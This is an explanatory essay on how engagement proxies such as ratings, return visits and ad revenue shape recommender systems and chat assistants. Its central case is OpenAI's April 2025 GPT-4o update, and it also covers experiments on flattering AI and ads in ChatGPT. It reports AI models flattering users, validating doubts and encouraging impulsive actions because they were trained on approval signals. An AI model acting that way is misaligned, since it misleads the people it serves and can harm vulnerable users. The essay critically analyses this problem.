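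A higher reward score does not always bring even short-term benefits. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how users will respond. In a two-week test, one version with higher scores did not significantly change clicks or time spent. Another version, which learned only from cases where the reward model seemed reliable, raised time spent by 0.23%. The comparison is rough because the two tests ran at different times against different controls.

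Pinterest's latest work returns to carefully chosen proxies. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) considered retention too sparse and delayed to train on directly, so they looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in activity among people who had been visiting at most one day a week. Only about 4% of these people became more active in this lasting way.

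Several measures of light browsing seemed to predict it, but the relation turned negative once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth still predicted it. These are only correlations between people's habits. Live tests of rewards for deeper sessions gave better evidence, and weekly active users rose by about 0.1% in them.

Wang and colleagues at Pinterest first used a reward that penalised posts people opened and left within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active. For them, a brief look was often a sign of interest, and the penalty was removing posts they might have liked. The team lowered the limit for these users to half a second, and in a month-long test the number of active users rose in both groups. Pinterest corrected its proxy after seeing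 what the proxy left out, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, but it found the problem only because it kept measuring after the first good result and looked at less regular users separately.

Companies rarely publish their failed attempts, so the typical gain is probably smaller than the published ones. All the rewards also measure some kind of use. When more use doesn't mean more benefit to the user, that benefit is an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, whether the reward is based on clicks or on visits over months.

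## Chat assistants: user approval, return visits and advertising

Companies that run feeds mostly infer from clicks and watch time whether people liked what they saw, while those that run chat assistants can also let users rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, training on these ratings helped make ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the new version within days, even though ratings seem closer to satisfaction than clicks are. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it now also has to weigh ad revenue against its users' trust.

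### How users' reactions enter training and launches

| Signal | Typical use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Training and A/B tests | People may approve of an answer because it agrees with them |
| Choice between two answers | Training and A/B tests | People choose before they have acted on the advice |
| Conversation length | Training, mainly of companion apps | A long conversation may be absorbing or a series of failed attempts |
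| Return the next day or week | A/B tests | People may come back out of habit or loneliness |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and checks its models. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before a launch, OpenAI tests the model on fixed sets of questions, checks its safety and has expert testers talk to it. It then runs an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the service.

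Training can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. A common way to learn from choices between answers is to give each answer a reward that fits this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the flattering answer gets a reward about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to maximise reward would flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred candour. Companies usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

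Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, made an early attempt to train for longer conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a second model to predict engagement, using signs such as whether users carried on talking. The chatbot wrote several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was weak by today's standards, so much of the gain may have come from filtering out nonsense. Developers of a model that seldom writes nonsense have less to gain from such filtering and may have to lengthen conversations by other means.

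### The flattering update of April 2025

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

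An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the old rewards put a candid answer 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 points after all three.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

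The expert testers were less enthusiastic. OpenAI says some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

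OpenAI had to decide whether to launch a model that had good test results but made its testers uneasy. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people in distress. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

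In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later said it would treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Checks for these problems therefore serve as guardrails, though some will depend on testers' judgement until OpenAI can measure the problems.

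The case is weaker evidence of a sign reversal than it may seem. The update was live for only a few days, so nobody knows whether it would have driven users away over several months. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have still liked it. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the version the company restored was also flattering. That version remained the default for hundreds of millions of people. The case does show that a model can get better ratings and more daily return visits even when the company itself considers it harmful.

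### Experiments on flattery and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether people want to return to a flattering model and how flattery affects their judgement. They first measured how common flattery is and found that, across 11 models, answers endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people's answers did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

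The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales:

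| Participants' answers | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, the flattering model made people 13% more likely to say they would use it again and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A company choosing between the two models by perceived quality, trust or intended reuse would have picked the flattering one.

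Making the reply warmer or more neutral did not change its effect on people's judgement. Telling participants that a human had written it did not change the effect either, although they trusted and liked such replies more. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "honest", so asking users whether an assistant is fair would not have exposed the problem.

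The live chat experiment is weaker evidence of worse judgement. In their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical model misled them. The first two experiments avoid this problem because the forum had judged the person in the dispute to be wrong. No experiment had a neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

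Also, participants only said they would come back, and they said so right after a single conversation. Someone who loses a friend after following flattering advice might trust the assistant less, or might never connect the loss to the advice. Only a study that follows people for months could show which is more common.

### Return visits as a company goal

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because the company's researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations, not usage. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

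In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and was better at challenging delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Like Google in its 2019 code yellow, OpenAI set a usage target while under pressure. Staff could meet the target by making the product more useful or harder to leave, and the memo does not show which they chose. OpenAI also let users pick a friendlier personality, which gives people more control but may bring back some of the flattery for those who want it most.

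Average return rates are also a poor measure of rare, serious harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. If a new model doubled that share, an A/B test would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and someone would have to be looking for it. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. If the people affected came back every day for hours, their visits would count in the new model's favour.

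Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of the people may have been unwell already. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, as the MIT Media Lab points out, and lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

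When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Many protested that its successors did not understand them as well. A count of return visits does not show whether they kept using GPT-4o because it helped them or because they had come to depend on it.

### How ads entered ChatGPT

Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news summary, reports that 35 million of the 800 million weekly users, or about 4%, were subscribers in late 2025, when OpenAI was planning $115 billion of capital spending by 2029. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on adults using the free version or Go, its cheaper subscription, while the more expensive subscriptions stayed free of ads (OpenAI, 2026).

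The first ads were labelled links with small pictures at the bottom of the chat. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found them harmless enough but compared them to Google's first ads 25 years earlier, which also began simply. OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying ads, and it soon did:

- In May it opened a self-service system for small advertisers.
- In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", described in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent paid for by the business.
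- The same month it opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers, as Hale (2026), in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, reports.
- In October it announced larger visual ads, which it would first test while ChatGPT was generating an image.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August, from tens of thousands of advertisers in over 40 countries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives 89 countries in late October. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. These figures don't measure what share of conversations contain an ad, which would be the closest equivalent of ad load.

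At a billion dollars a year, OpenAI's ad revenue is about 0.4% of what Google's search business earns, and about $1 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. The effect of ads on subscriptions could therefore matter more than the ad revenue itself. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so if ads persuaded one weekly user in 240 to subscribe, OpenAI would earn as much again. If ads deterred that many people from subscribing, the loss would cancel out the ad revenue. At Pandora, more ads increased subscriptions but drove away more people than they converted.

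### How OpenAI chooses an ad

The system starts from the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several turns. According to EconoTimes, the steps are:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries and uses them to find ads that might fit.
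2. A language model nominates candidates from the conversation.
3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply OpenAI's rules and the advertisers' budgets.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and at what price.
5. A last check removes ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late.

The ad appears below the answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it. This outline includes no correction for long-term effects like the one Google added to its auction in 2011. A misleading ad in ChatGPT could do wider damage than one on a search results page, because users may blame the assistant and trust its answers less.

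OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. It also tries to keep ads out of conversations where people are emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The models and code that choose ads are separate from those that write answers, so advertisers cannot pay to be recommended in an answer.

Even with this separation, ad revenue could still influence which answering model OpenAI launches. Suppose that one model settles a shopping question in two replies, another takes three, and half of all replies have an ad under them. The slower model shows 50% more ads per question. If OpenAI chose between them on revenue per user, it would launch the slower one, even though the ad system had not changed any answers. Bing's ranking bug raised revenue in a similar way. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to keep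 ad revenue out of its launch decisions as well.

OpenAI partly addressed this problem in its January 2026 advertising principles by stating that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?* also quotes a promise to put "user trust and user experience over revenue". But a company can avoid optimising for time spent and still pursue other measures of engagement, such as daily users, which OpenAI sought to increase in October 2025.

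Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wants the company to judge ads by whether they help people get things done, AdExchanger reports. OpenAI has given advertisers tools to track what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up. OpenAI argues that this lets it judge its systems by real outcomes as well as the number of ads shown. A purchase is better evidence of a useful ad than a click, because misleading ads can also attract clicks. But a purchase is still the advertiser's goal, and it counts the same even if the buyer later regrets it.

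### Have ads changed how people use ChatGPT?

OpenAI says that ads have not measurably changed how people use its app, but it has published no effect sizes. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". According to Noble Studios, a marketing agency, OpenAI's David Dugan said at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June that the share of people who dismiss an ad by clicking its X had halved since launch.

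A fall in dismissals could mean that the ads have become more relevant. It could also mean that users are developing ads blindness, since people who have stopped looking at ads don't bother to close them. Or the people who disliked ads most may have subscribed or left. OpenAI could check for blindness with a version of Google's cookie-day comparison.

The lack of a measurable change in use is also weak evidence, because ads had been running for only about four months. At Pandora, the effect on listening took more than a year to level off. People may also have seen few ads. OpenAI has signed deals with two ad technology companies to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. As more advertisers buy that space, people will see more ads even if OpenAI never changes its rules, so the early measurements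 will no longer apply.

There appear to be no public independent measurements of how the ads affect trust or retention. Outside researchers have started by studying who sees the ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). To measure the effect on retention, OpenAI would need a holdout group of free users who see no ads for at least a year. It has enough users for this. Under the earlier assumptions about sessions per user, detecting a 0.3% change in visits takes about 1.8 million people in each group.

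### Ads inside answers, and companies that refuse them

Other companies have put ads closer to the answer. In 2024 Google began showing ads in the United States in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In 2025 it started testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search. OpenAI still places its ads below the answer, but an OpenAI executive says in the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company wants them to become "very native", meaning that they fit into the way people use ChatGPT.

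In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme version, a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers. They assigned 179 people to see no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. People struggled to notice the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. A short A/B test of user ratings could therefore favour hidden ads, because people would lose trust only after finding out about them. The study was small and ChatGPT labels its ads, so the result points to a risk of one possible design but isn't evidence about ChatGPT's current design.

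Anthropic has declined to show ads in its assistant, Claude, and Aesop Academy (2026) noted that this was still the case in May. In *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 post, Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, which matters to people who cannot afford a subscription.

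Refusing ads removes only one of a company's reasons to encourage more use. A company that depends on subscriptions also needs people to come back, because those who stop using an assistant eventually stop paying for it. ChatGPT had no ads when HH won its A/B test, partly because users were more likely to come back daily.
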